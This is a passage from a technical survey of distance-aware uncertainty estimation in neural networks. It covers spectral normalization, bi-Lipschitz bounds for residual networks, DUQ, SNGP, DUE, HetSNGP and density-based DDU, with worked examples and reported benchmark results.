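4. If σ exceeds the chosen bound c, multiply W by c/σ. Otherwise leave W as it is.

The fourth step is the version in SNGP. Miyato and colleagues always divide by σ, which sets the norm to 1.

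A matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. Power iteration starting from a vector with two equal coordinates estimates this norm as 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Training needs only one round per step, because the weights change little between steps and the method reuses u from the previous step. Miyato and colleagues measured the true norms during training and found that most stayed within 0.05 of the target.

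If c is 1.5 in this example, the method halves the whole matrix. The first coordinate then grows by a factor of 1.5, and the second, which used to keep its size, shrinks by half. Spectral normalization therefore supplies only the upper bound. On its own, it can bring inputs closer together, and it allows singular values of zero, which erase some directions.

### The bound for residual networks

The lower bound comes from residual connections. A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is the part with the weights. Suppose g is α-Lipschitz, which means that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor α. The block then moves two inputs towards each other by at most α times their distance:

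‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) × ‖x − x′‖.

By the same reasoning, it moves them apart by at most the same amount, which gives an upper factor of 1 + α. In a chain of n blocks the factors multiply, so the whole network is bi-Lipschitz with

L1 = (1 − α)ⁿ and L2 = (1 + α)ⁿ,

provided that α is below 1 and all the blocks have the same number of inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues apply this result to ResNets and Transformers alike, although the attention layers in Transformers raise a separate problem.

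The guarantee is weak even when its conditions hold. For α = 0.5 and ten blocks, L1 is about 0.001 and L2 about 58, so two pairs of inputs separated by the same distance could have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,000. An input 100 units from the nearest training point might have features only 0.1 units away, and the GP in the earlier examples would then give it a variance of about 0.02, hardly more than at the training point. To keep the ratio of L2 to L1 below 10 over ten blocks, α must be no more than about 0.11, which means each block can change its input only slightly.

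These are worst cases, and a trained network may do much better. But the lower bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a block with g(x) = −αx multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − α. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a higher bound of 1/(1 + α) in an appendix, but the same example shows that this bound is wrong. The paper is mainly about a more serious problem, which is that the networks used in practice don't meet the theorem's conditions.

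### Where practice departs from the theorem

The usual bounds on the weights are too large to guarantee that distances are preserved. According to Smith and colleagues, earlier work on these methods typically set c between 3 and 6, and mostly found that values above 1 gave better results. At α = 6, the factor 1 − α is negative, so the lower bound gives no guarantee, while the upper bound over ten blocks is about 280 million. Collapse is already possible at α = 1. For example, if g(x) = ReLU(−x), the block x + g(x) leaves positive numbers unchanged but maps every negative number to zero.

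Liu and colleagues tune c on validation data. One reason is that a strict bound pushes the blocks towards passing on their inputs unchanged, which limits what the network can learn. Another is that dropout and batch normalization also rescale the signal, so the chosen value of c is not the block's actual Lipschitz constant.

Image networks also reduce the number of dimensions. As the previous section showed, some inputs must then share features, so the extractor cannot be bi-Lipschitz. Smith and colleagues describe how to construct two distant images with nearly the same features. If a network turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, then every image has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps in roughly the same direction lead to a distant image, and smaller steps leave a smaller difference in features. Liu and colleagues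 aim to preserve distances only approximately, because they consider exact preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable". Reversible networks avoid the problem by never reducing the dimension, but they need more memory and are harder to train.

Convolutions cause a further gap, because implementations only approximate their spectral norms. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Miyato and colleagues rearrange the kernel into an ordinary matrix and use that matrix's norm. For a single 3 × 3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3, this norm is 1. But where brightness is uniform, the convolution adds nine equal values and divides by 3, which triples the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a different approximation for kernels larger than 1 × 1, but it too can fall below the true norm. With either method, a layer may exceed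 the bound even when its approximate norm is within it.

Batch normalization, a standard component of ResNets, divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 therefore stretches distances tenfold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured this stretch factor in trained ResNets and found values of up to about 12, with 95% of the channels above 1. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, so a convolution with a norm of 0.95 followed by a channel with a factor of 12 could stretch distances by a factor of about 11. DUE also limits the batch normalization layers, which gives a finite upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances, but the lower bound still requires α to be below 1.

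### The low-frequency defence

If the theorem doesn't apply, the good results reported for these methods need another explanation. Smith and colleagues look for one in the frequency content of images. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as the outline of a coat against its background, and high frequencies are fine details, such as the weave of the cloth.

A network usually reduces the size of an image by a convolution followed by decimation, which keeps, for example, every second pixel. Decimation turns a row of pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 into a row of 1s, the same as a uniform row, so fine patterns can collapse onto coarse ones. After two such halvings, the network can still distinguish patterns that repeat every 8 pixels or more. It is therefore useful to ask whether the residual blocks preserve differences at those low frequencies.

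Smith and colleagues prove that a block does so under two conditions. The first is the usual one, that α is below 1. The second is that the low-frequency band contains at least as much of the difference between the two inputs as any other band of the same width. The critical step in the proof concerns ReLU, the only part of the block that mixes frequencies. ReLU smears the spectrum of the difference, which cannot increase the amount in a band that already contains the most. For the result to cover the whole network, the second condition must hold at every layer before a reduction in size, and they don't prove that it does.

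They tested both the condition and the conclusion on small Wide ResNets. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, low frequencies dominated in 86% of cases at the input but in only about 18 to 25% after the first stage. The conclusion held far more often. The table gives the share of cases in which the learned part of the block shrank low-frequency distances, as the proof requires.

| Bound on the learned part | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
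|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Smith and colleagues interpret this result as support for their explanation, and it is good evidence that residual networks trained on such images tend to keep low-frequency differences. It is weaker evidence that spectral normalization helps, because networks with no bound did about as well as those with a bound of 6 or 9. This suggests that the architecture and ordinary training account for much of the effect, which ablations test more directly. The test also compared images from the datasets the networks were trained for, whereas feature collapse mainly concerns unfamiliar images.

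A deliberate search did find collapsed inputs. Smith and colleagues started from a real image and took many small random steps, removing from each step the component that would change the features most. Across 1,000 images, this changed the pixels a lot and the features little, even when they restricted the steps to low frequencies. They then added filters that removed high frequencies after every block, so that the second condition of the proof held throughout. The search could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly the same, which supports the theorem, but accuracy dropped sharply. High-frequency changes still went undetected, so the argument does not guarantee distinct features for an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in fine texture.

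### Measuring distance awareness directly

Ataei and colleagues propose a way to measure distance awareness in a trained model without relying on bounds. Their score, sampled distance awareness (SDA), is the share of randomly chosen test points for which the model's uncertainty rises or stays level as the point moves directly away from the nearest reference point. If uncertainty changed in a random direction, SDA would be about 50%.

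They developed it for networks built from splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. An existing method, DAREK, computes an error bound for such a network from the distance to the knots, one coordinate at a time. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound also falls to zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there may be no data. Five knots in two dimensions produce 20 of these fictitious knots. The proposed correction uses a ramp that rises with distance from the nearest real knot. Except very close to that knot, the correction replaces the bound with the ramp wherever the ramp is higher.

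In a two-dimensional test, DAREK had an SDA of 84 to 87%, and the correction raised it above 99%. A GP scored 100%, while two ensembles of five networks scored 45% and 53%. On face images reduced to 100 numbers each, DAREK scored about 96%, the corrected version 98 to 99.9%, the GP 99.6%, and the ensembles 50 to 52%. The ensemble results fit the earlier point that disagreement between networks need not grow with distance from the data.

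The corrected method's near-perfect scores are less informative, because the ramp is a measure of distance to the nearest knot. In the two-dimensional test, the score also measured distance only from the five training points used as knots. All 1,000 training points together covered the square evenly, so a point far from every knot could still be right beside a training point.

Ataei and colleagues did not test SNGP or DUE, and SDA as defined would be a poor test of feature collapse. It counts unchanged uncertainty as a pass, so a model with the same uncertainty everywhere scores 100%. In the running example, moving (1, 100) further from (1, 0) does not change the feature x1 or any uncertainty computed from it, so the collapsed input passes. Requiring the uncertainty to rise by some minimum amount would fix this.

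## Output layers whose uncertainty grows with distance

A feature extractor that keeps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones is useful only if the output layer becomes more uncertain as that distance grows, which an ordinary linear layer does not. DUQ replaces the linear layer with a set of class centres, while SNGP and DUE replace it with approximate Gaussian processes (GPs). HetSNGP adds a model of label noise to SNGP.

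### DUQ: one centre per class

DUQ stores a centre, or centroid, for each class and measures how close an input comes to it. For class c, it multiplies the feature vector h(x) by a weight matrix W_c and compares the result with the centroid e_c:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²)).

Here n is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away. With ℓ = 0.1, the value van Amersfoort and colleagues chose for their image experiments, the score is 0.61 if every coordinate is off by 0.1 and 0.01 if every coordinate is off by 0.3. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and uncertainty is high when that score is low.

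Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to one, so a classifier of cats and dogs can give a photograph of a bridge a score near zero for both classes. Each class also has its own matrix W_c, which can remove differences that are irrelevant to that class, so there is less need for the shared extractor to discard them for every class.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for one example is

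−Σ [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)],

where the sum runs over the classes, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This one-against-all loss pulls an example towards its own centroid and pushes it away from the rest.

The centroids themselves follow a moving average. For each class, DUQ keeps a running sum M_c of the vectors W_c h(x) and a running count N_c of the examples. After each batch, it updates both and divides:

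M_c ← γM_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of the vectors W_c h(x) for class c in the batch)

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) × (number of examples of class c in the batch)

e_c = M_c / N_c.

With γ = 0.999, a batch loses half its influence after about 690 further batches, so the centroids move slowly. Networks of this kind date back to the 1990s, but researchers abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients became too small to learn from. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit the moving average and the new loss with solving these problems. The method also needs weight decay, because the loss otherwise keeps pushing the centroids further apart.

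On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DUQ separated familiar images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary softmax network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ scored only 0.861. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and increased the time for one pass through the training data from 27 seconds to 103. The softmax network took 21 seconds. DUQ therefore took about as much computation to train as an ensemble of five, but its predictions were about four times faster.

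The penalty also caused trouble on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Switching to spectral normalization and choosing settings carefully made training succeed, but the results remained erratic. DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3 for detecting house numbers, and DDU, which fits densities to the features after training, scored 89.6 ± 1.6. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) keeps DUQ's centroids but replaces the penalized extractor with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

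### Why ambiguous and novel inputs look the same to DUQ

Suppose some handwritten digits could be either a 3 or an 8, and their training labels are evenly split between the two. The one-against-all loss for these digits is then smallest when both classes score 0.5. To produce these scores, the network can place the two centroids close together and map the ambiguous digits between them. Now suppose the network is given a letter, a kind of input absent from the training data, and its features lie at a distance from the centroid for 3 that also gives a score of 0.5, with all other scores near zero. DUQ's uncertainty depends only on the highest score, so it is the same for the ambiguous digits and the letter.

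The two cases have different full lists of scores in this example, but these lists do not reliably distinguish them, since a novel input can also lie equally far from two centroids. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The software library *probly* (2026) treats DUQ's score as a measure of total uncertainty.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process made of cosines

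An exact GP on 50,000 training images requires a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP avoids this by turning the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of inputs. It takes the feature vector h(x) and computes D new numbers, the random features:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) × cos(W h(x) + b).

SNGP draws the entries of W from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, then keeps them fixed. The amplitude σ² is the variance of the GP before it is fitted to any data. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024.

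The inner product of two such vectors approximates the usual distance-based kernel. To see why, take one row w of W and one entry of b, and call the arguments of the cosine for two inputs a and a′. By a standard identity,

2 cos(a) cos(a′) = cos(a − a′) + cos(a + a′).

The second term averages to zero over the random values of b. In the first term, b cancels, leaving the cosine of w·(h(x) − h(x′)). Its average over the normal distribution of w is exactly exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two feature vectors. With 1,024 random features and σ² = 1, two distant inputs typically have a kernel value within about 0.03 of zero.

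The score for each class, also called its logit, is the inner product φ(x)·β, where β is that class's vector of 1,024 trainable weights. The complete procedure is:

1. Train β and the extractor together by gradient descent on the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on the size of β. Apply spectral normalization to the extractor's weights at every step.
2. During the last pass through the data, add up the precision matrix

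   P = I + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ,

   where I is the identity matrix, φ_i is the vector of random features for training example i, and p_i is the probability that the model gives the class for that example.
3. Invert P once to get the covariance matrix of β.
4. For a new input, compute the mean logit φ(x)·β and the variance φ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(x).

Steps 2 and 3 are a Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the loss at that point determines the Gaussian's spread. The more sharply the loss rises in a direction, the less the weights can vary along it. Strictly, the extractor should stay fixed while P accumulates, but Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train it made no significant difference.

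The factor p(1 − p) makes some training examples reduce the variance more than others. It is 0.25 for an example with a probability of 50% and about 0.02 for one with 98%, so one example at 50% reduces the variance about as much as 13 at 98%. The variance in SNGP therefore also depends on the labels, through the model's predictions, whereas in the introduction's regression example it depended only on the positions of the training points.

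SNGP's variance reflects uncertainty about the output weights but not about the feature extractor. If two very different extractors fit the data equally well, SNGP still uses only one. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a limitation of deterministic methods generally, which, unlike ensembles, cannot represent several distinct explanations of the data.

### From variance to confidence

To turn the mean and variance into a probability, SNGP should average the softmax over all plausible logits. One way is to draw random logits from their Gaussian distribution, which is cheap because it needs no further passes through the network. In their 2022 experiments, Liu and colleagues use a formula called the mean-field approximation instead:

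probabilities = softmax(mean logits / √(1 + λ × variance)),

with λ usually set to π/8, or about 0.39. They found that the two approaches perform similarly.

The division can have little effect on confidence. In a two-class problem, a mean logit of 4 gives a confidence of 98% when the variance is 0.01. Raising the variance to 1 divides the logit by 1.18 and lowers the confidence only to 97%. Confidence drops substantially only if the mean logit also falls or the variance becomes much larger.

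In a GP with a distance-based kernel, the mean does fall. Suppose that 5,000 training examples have identical features and about 98% of them belong to one class, so the model learns a logit of 4 there. With σ² = 1, each example adds about 0.018 to the precision in the direction of φ. The total is about 89, and the variance is 1/89, or 0.01. Away from these examples, an exact kernel gives the following values:

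| Feature distance | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence from the mean alone | Confidence after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.64 | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 51.1% | 50.9% |

Almost the whole decline comes from the mean. The random features make the decline less smooth, since cosines don't decay with distance. Their error of about 0.03 in the kernel shifts a distant logit by about 0.12 in this example, which changes the confidence by about 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues observed the same effect in a one-dimensional regression test, where it appeared as small periodic ripples in the prediction.

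Far from the data the variance approaches the amplitude σ², so σ² limits how much the variance can lower the confidence. If a logit were still 4 there, the confidence would be 86% with σ² = 10 and 65% with σ² = 100. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude that gives the best log loss on a small set of held-out familiar data. They liken this to temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant to improve calibration. But familiar data provide little evidence about how low the confidence should be far away.

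They also report that the amplitude hardly affects OOD detection, and suggest this is because multiplying every uncertainty by a constant preserves their ranking. This is true of the variance, but not of the softmax confidence they use for detection. For example, an input with a logit of 4 and a variance of 1 has higher confidence than one with a logit of 3 and a variance of 0.01, but multiplying both variances by 10 reverses the order. The small effect of the amplitude in their experiments must therefore come from the data.

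SNGP can in principle distinguish the ambiguous digit from the unfamiliar letter. Both may have a mean logit of zero and a confidence of 50%, but the variance is low for the digit and high for the letter. Users can see this difference only by looking at the variance, because the final probability combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

The extra computation is modest. In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues measured 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for their method, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

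### DUE: a few reference points in feature space

DUE approximates the GP with inducing points, a small number of artificial inputs that stand in for the full training set. The model learns their positions, along with a mean and a variance for the function's value at each one. Computing time then grows linearly instead of cubically with the number of training points, and quadratically with the number of inducing points.

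For a kernel with amplitude 1 and a single inducing point, the variance at feature distance d is

1 − (1 − S) × k(d)²,

where S is the learned variance at the inducing point. If S is 0.01, this nearly matches the introduction's formula for one training point. Far from every inducing point the variance returns to 1 however large the training set is, whereas SNGP's variance can shrink everywhere as data accumulate, because its 1,024 weights become ever more certain. DUE has a different weakness, in that it measures distance to the inducing points and not to the training data. A rare but familiar kind of image could look novel if no inducing point is near it.

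Earlier models of this type needed a separate phase of ordinary training first. van Amersfoort and colleagues train DUE from scratch:

1. Compute the features of 1,000 random training images with the untrained extractor.
2. Group these features into clusters with the k-means algorithm, and use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points.
3. Set the kernel's length scale to the average distance between pairs of these features.
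4. Train the extractor, the inducing points and the GP's other settings together on a lower bound of the log marginal likelihood, with spectral normalization at every step.

Placing the inducing points in feature space takes advantage of how training groups images by class. Ten points were enough on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Accuracy was 95.6% with ten points and 95.5% with 1,000, and the likelihood of the test labels hardly changed. Both measures use test images from the same distribution as the training data, so they can't be used to detect feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues don't report whether more points would improve OOD detection.

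With ten points, DUE took 107 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 103 for a softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a 3% increase, but these figures give about 4%. To make a prediction, DUE runs the network once, draws 32 random samples from the GP, and averages their softmax probabilities.

DUE can also predict numbers, which DUQ's one-against-all loss doesn't allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this by predicting how much a treatment would help each individual in about 750 cases derived from the Infant Health and Development Program. DUE's typical error on the remaining cases was 0.91 when it passed a random 10% to an expert, and 0.48 when it passed on the 10% with the highest uncertainty. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. On a harder version with shifted data, where half the cases were passed on, DUE's error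 fell from 1.63 to 1.05 and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19. In relative terms, using uncertainty to choose the cases reduced DUE's error clearly more than the ensemble's on the original data, but only slightly more on the shifted data.

### The two-moons picture

Researchers usually illustrate these methods with the two-moons dataset, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. After training a model, they colour every point of the plane by the model's uncertainty.

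An ordinary network is uncertain only in a narrow band along the boundary between the crescents and highly confident everywhere else, right up to the edges of the picture. An ensemble looks much the same, which van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute to its members all extending the boundary in nearly the same direction. DUQ, SNGP and DUE are confident only on the crescents, and their uncertainty rises in every direction away from them, including into the gap between them. SNGP's picture closely resembles that of an exact GP on the raw coordinates. In variants with a less constrained extractor, the confident regions spread again.

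This is good evidence that the output layers work as intended when the features preserve distances. It is much weaker evidence that they work on photographs, for which straight-line distance between inputs is a poor measure of novelty. The networks here also turn two coordinates into 128 features, so they don't have to discard anything. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the bound on each layer to 0.95, which satisfies the condition for a lower bound on distances. On CIFAR-10 they set it to 3, and the network compresses the image.

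### SNGP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main test of SNGP on images uses a Wide ResNet 28-10, a residual network with 28 layers. In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with the same network using an ordinary output layer, and with an ensemble of ten such ordinary networks. The figures are averages over ten random seeds. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar distortions.

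| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 |
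| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of ten | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.812 |

SNGP's largest gains are in calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its calibration error is less than a quarter of the plain network's and less than half of the ensemble's, and it is almost as accurate as the plain network. Part of this improvement may come from tuning the amplitude on held-out data. A comparison with a temperature-scaled plain network would have helped test this, because temperature scaling makes a similar adjustment without distance awareness.

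The gains in OOD detection are smaller. The AUROC rose by 0.014 on CIFAR-10, where a version with the GP layer but no spectral normalization did just as well. It rose by 0.047 on CIFAR-100, but the reported spread of each figure is about 0.02. The unfamiliar images in these tests were also house numbers, which are easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles. When the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR dataset, SNGP hardly improved on the plain network (0.902 against 0.893 for CIFAR-10, and 0.798 against 0.795 for CIFAR-100). The ensemble did better than both, with 0.914 and 0.814.

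The choice of score matters as much as the choice of model. The AUROCs in the table use the highest softmax probability as the score. Liu and colleagues also tried the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on both the absolute size of the logits and the differences between them. Using it raised SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960 to 0.984, a larger gain than they got from replacing the plain network with SNGP.

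Van Amersfoort and colleagues got results less favourable to SNGP when they ran the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test for their paper on DUE. SNGP scored 0.940 and the plain network 0.932, a difference about the size of the standard errors. DUE scored 0.958, and an ensemble of only five networks scored highest, at 0.967. The DUE paper used the entropy of the prediction as its measure of uncertainty and averaged over five runs, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Each group also found its own method to be the best single network. Together, the two papers support a small advantage for SNGP over a plain network on this test, but not a clear ranking of the single-network methods, or of SNGP and ensembles.

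### HetSNGP: adding label noise

SNGP's GP captures uncertainty about which function fits the data, but it has no separate component for unreliable labels. This matters for datasets such as ImageNet, which has about 100 dog breed classes that people often confuse. In *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) therefore add random noise to the logits, with a size and pattern that depend on the input. They call the result HetSNGP, after "heteroscedastic", the statistical term for noise that varies with the input.

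The model assumes that each label arises in three steps. A GP on the features produces a vector f of logits, one per class. Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C(x) is then added to f to give a second vector u, and the label is the class with the largest entry of u. C(x) can represent confusion between particular classes. If two breeds look alike in a picture, the noise on their logits can be large while the noise on the logits of all car classes stays small.

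For a dataset with 21,843 classes, which is the size of the full ImageNet collection, C(x) would have about 477 million entries for every input. Fortuin and colleagues approximate it as

C(x) = V(x)V(x)ᵀ + a diagonal matrix,

where V(x) has one row per class but only a few columns. With ten columns, about 240,000 numbers are enough. A small additional layer computes them from the same features h(x) that the GP uses. To make a prediction, HetSNGP draws random samples of both the output weights and the noise, applies softmax to each sampled set of logits and averages the results. These draws again need only one pass through the extractor.

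Fortuin and colleagues report that HetSNGP generally keeps both SNGP's performance on OOD inputs and the label-noise method's calibration on familiar ones. It outperformed their baselines on some shifted datasets, including corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They don't expect it to help on every task, and the extra component adds little on familiar data whose noise is the same for all inputs.

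HetSNGP has separate terms for the two kinds of uncertainty that DUQ merges, but only the GP is distance-aware. The layer that computes C(x) can extrapolate arbitrarily far from the training data, so its estimate of label noise for a novel input may be large or small. Feature collapse affects both terms, since both depend on h(x).

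## Measuring the density of features after training

DUQ, SNGP and DUE each need a special output layer during training. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues think this layer is unnecessary if the features are well behaved. They train an ordinary softmax classifier and then measure how densely the training examples fill each region of its feature space. An input whose features fall in a sparse region counts as unfamiliar. Adding similar inputs to the training set raises the density there, so the estimated uncertainty falls, as epistemic uncertainty should.

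This approach still requires a good feature extractor, since no density model can separate inputs that have the same features. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore keep SNGP's residual connections and spectral normalization and drop only its output layer.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues had already fitted Gaussians to the features of a trained network in 2018. Their detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. For a new feature vector z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

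M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the smallest of these distances is the novelty score. The inverse covariance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 unit adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 100 in the second.

According to Mukhoti and colleagues, this detector needed extra steps to be competitive. Lee and colleagues perturbed each input before scoring it, combined scores from several layers, and tuned the detector on held-out OOD data. The tuning is the hardest step to justify in practice because it requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs the detector is meant to detect. Mukhoti and colleagues suspect that the steps were necessary because nothing prevented feature collapse.

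A small example shows what distance and density add to a class probability. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, have Gaussian features with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and identity covariance. The density at a point is the average of the two class densities there. The last column of the table gives the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of Lee and colleagues' score.

| Features | Probability of B | Density | Squared distance to nearest class | Relative distance |
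|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.080 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.022 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 8) | 0.9997 | 0.000000000000001 | 64 | −0.8 |

The point (0, 0) is ambiguous but not especially unusual, since its density is about a quarter of that at the centre of class B. The point (2, 8) is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Its density is almost zero, but its class probability is the same as at the centre of class B because the two classes differ only in the first feature.

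### The relative Mahalanobis distance

With hundreds of features, ordinary variation can hide a small but important deviation. Suppose 630 of a network's 640 features have the same distribution in every class. For a familiar input, these features contribute about 630 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 35. If an unfamiliar class differs only in the other ten features, and this adds 16 to the squared distance, the increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

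The relative Mahalanobis distance removes the shared part. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the squared distance M_0 under this Gaussian:

relative distance = (smallest M_c(z)) − M_0(z).

Features with the same distribution in every class contribute equally to both terms and cancel out. The score then depends on the features that distinguish the classes, which helps if unfamiliar inputs also differ in those features.

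This assumption fails in the two-class example. The overall Gaussian has mean (0, 0), variance 5 in the first feature and variance 1 in the second. At (2, 8), M_0 is 4/5 + 64 = 64.8, so the relative distance is 64 − 64.8 = −0.8, the same as at the centre of class B. The relative distance does not reflect the extreme deviation in the second feature, and of the three points, it is highest at the ambiguous point (0, 0), which therefore counts as the most unusual.

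### DDU step by step

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses the density itself and gives each class its own covariance matrix:

1. Train a residual network with the usual classification loss and with spectral normalization.
2. Pass the training images through the finished network once. For each class, compute its share of the data π_c and the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its feature vectors.
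3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density and the sum runs over the classes. A low log density means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, don't trust the softmax probabilities.

DDU makes two small changes to the network that help it retain more of the input. In a standard residual network, the shortcut around a block that shrinks the image uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch, so DDU averages all four instead. DDU also uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

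Separate covariance matrices matter most when unfamiliar images resemble the training data. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a shared matrix gave an AUROC of 0.984 against SVHN house numbers, slightly above the 0.979 with separate matrices. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the shared matrix gave 0.829, compared with 0.913 for separate ones.

But estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class requires more data. With 640 features, each symmetric matrix has 205,120 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors in 640 dimensions has no inverse, so the Gaussian density is undefined unless one adjusts the matrix, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

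### Why one Gaussian model should not do both jobs

Bayes' rule can turn the fitted Gaussians into class probabilities, which might seem to make the softmax layer redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the best Gaussians for describing the features are generally not the best ones for predicting the labels. For a model of features z and labels y,

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z).

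The first term on the right measures how good the class probabilities are, and the second measures how good the density is. Fitting one Gaussian to each labelled class maximizes the sum of the two terms over the training data, but it usually doesn't maximize either term on its own.

Suppose someone flips 4% of the labels in the two-class example at random. No feature vector moves, so the original two Gaussians still describe the density perfectly. But they give class B a probability of 99.97% at (2, 0), where only 96% of the labels are B. Refitting one Gaussian to each labelled class makes the density estimate worse without fixing the probability. The mislabelled points raise each Gaussian's variance in the first feature from 1 to 1.61. The estimated density at (0, 0) doubles, and the probability of B at (2, 0) is still 99%.

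On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified images almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their calibration error was nearly twice as high (0.041 against 0.022). DDU therefore takes its class probabilities from the softmax layer and uses the Gaussians only for density. Temperature scaling can then improve the probabilities without changing the density.

The softmax layer cannot do both jobs either. When two networks assign 99% probability to opposite classes, as in the introduction's example, each network's entropy is low despite their disagreement. For an ambiguous input to which both networks assign 50:50 probabilities, each network's entropy is high. The entropy of either network alone would therefore rank the ambiguous input as more uncertain than the one they disagree about. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble disagrees more about one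 input than another, and its averaged predictions have the same entropy for both, at least one member must give the more disputed input the lower entropy.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothing

Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous examples, so they rarely show whether a score separates ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to test this. Half of its images are ordinary handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other half are generated digits with several plausible labels, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9. For the unfamiliar images, they used clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST.

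They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST. LeNet and VGG-16 have neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, and the ResNet-18 has both. The table shows how well two scores from each network separated clothing from digits.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
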